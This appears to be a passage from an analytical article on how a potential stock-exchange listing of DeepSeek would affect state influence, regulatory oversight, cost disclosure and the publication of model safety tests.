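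A small stake can matter if it comes with special rights. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed entity held 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and had a seat on its board. Huxiu's July article said the AI fund's voting rights at DeepSeek relate to computing power, but no other account confirms this. A listing could make this clearer because DeepSeek would have to disclose any special rights. It would also normally have to end them before applying.

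Regulators would gain more power than state shareholders would, because DeepSeek would need their approval for the IPO and usually for later share sales. They could also investigate its disclosures and punish Liang personally for false ones. In January, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) proposed stricter rules for controllers and senior managers of listed companies, partly to protect small investors. But the state already has strong powers over DeepSeek, since it approves public AI services and could restrict exports of models whether or not the company lists.

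### Model safety

The exchange's conditions for AI companies would not require DeepSeek to publish tests of whether its models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The conditions cover official approvals, data protection and national security. DeepSeek would have to show that it had completed the government's safety assessments for public chatbots, but it would not have to disclose the results.

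A clause on scientific ethics in the STAR listing rules requires companies that develop new AI technology to proceed cautiously and fully assess its possible effects and reliability. The clause does not require them to publish the assessment, but companies must disclose serious breaches of their social responsibilities and explain what they are doing about them.

The most detailed safety disclosure might come later, in a sustainability report. The exchange requires these reports from companies in its leading indexes, including the STAR 50, which DeepSeek would probably join. The reports cover topics including scientific ethics, product safety and data security. DeepSeek could meet the requirement by describing its policies and committees, without giving test results for each model.

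A listing can reveal more about a company's costs. Zhipu's prospectus disclosed its computing fees, a kind of cost that DeepSeek has never published. But companies write prospectuses for prospective investors, so they describe harmful output mainly as a risk of fines, lawsuits or lost customers. DeepSeek could leave out a dangerous ability that was unlikely to affect its business.

DeepSeek voluntarily published safety tests alongside its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. After a listing, Liang would still mostly decide whether the company does so for future models, but DeepSeek would have to announce any serious incident that was likely to move its share price.
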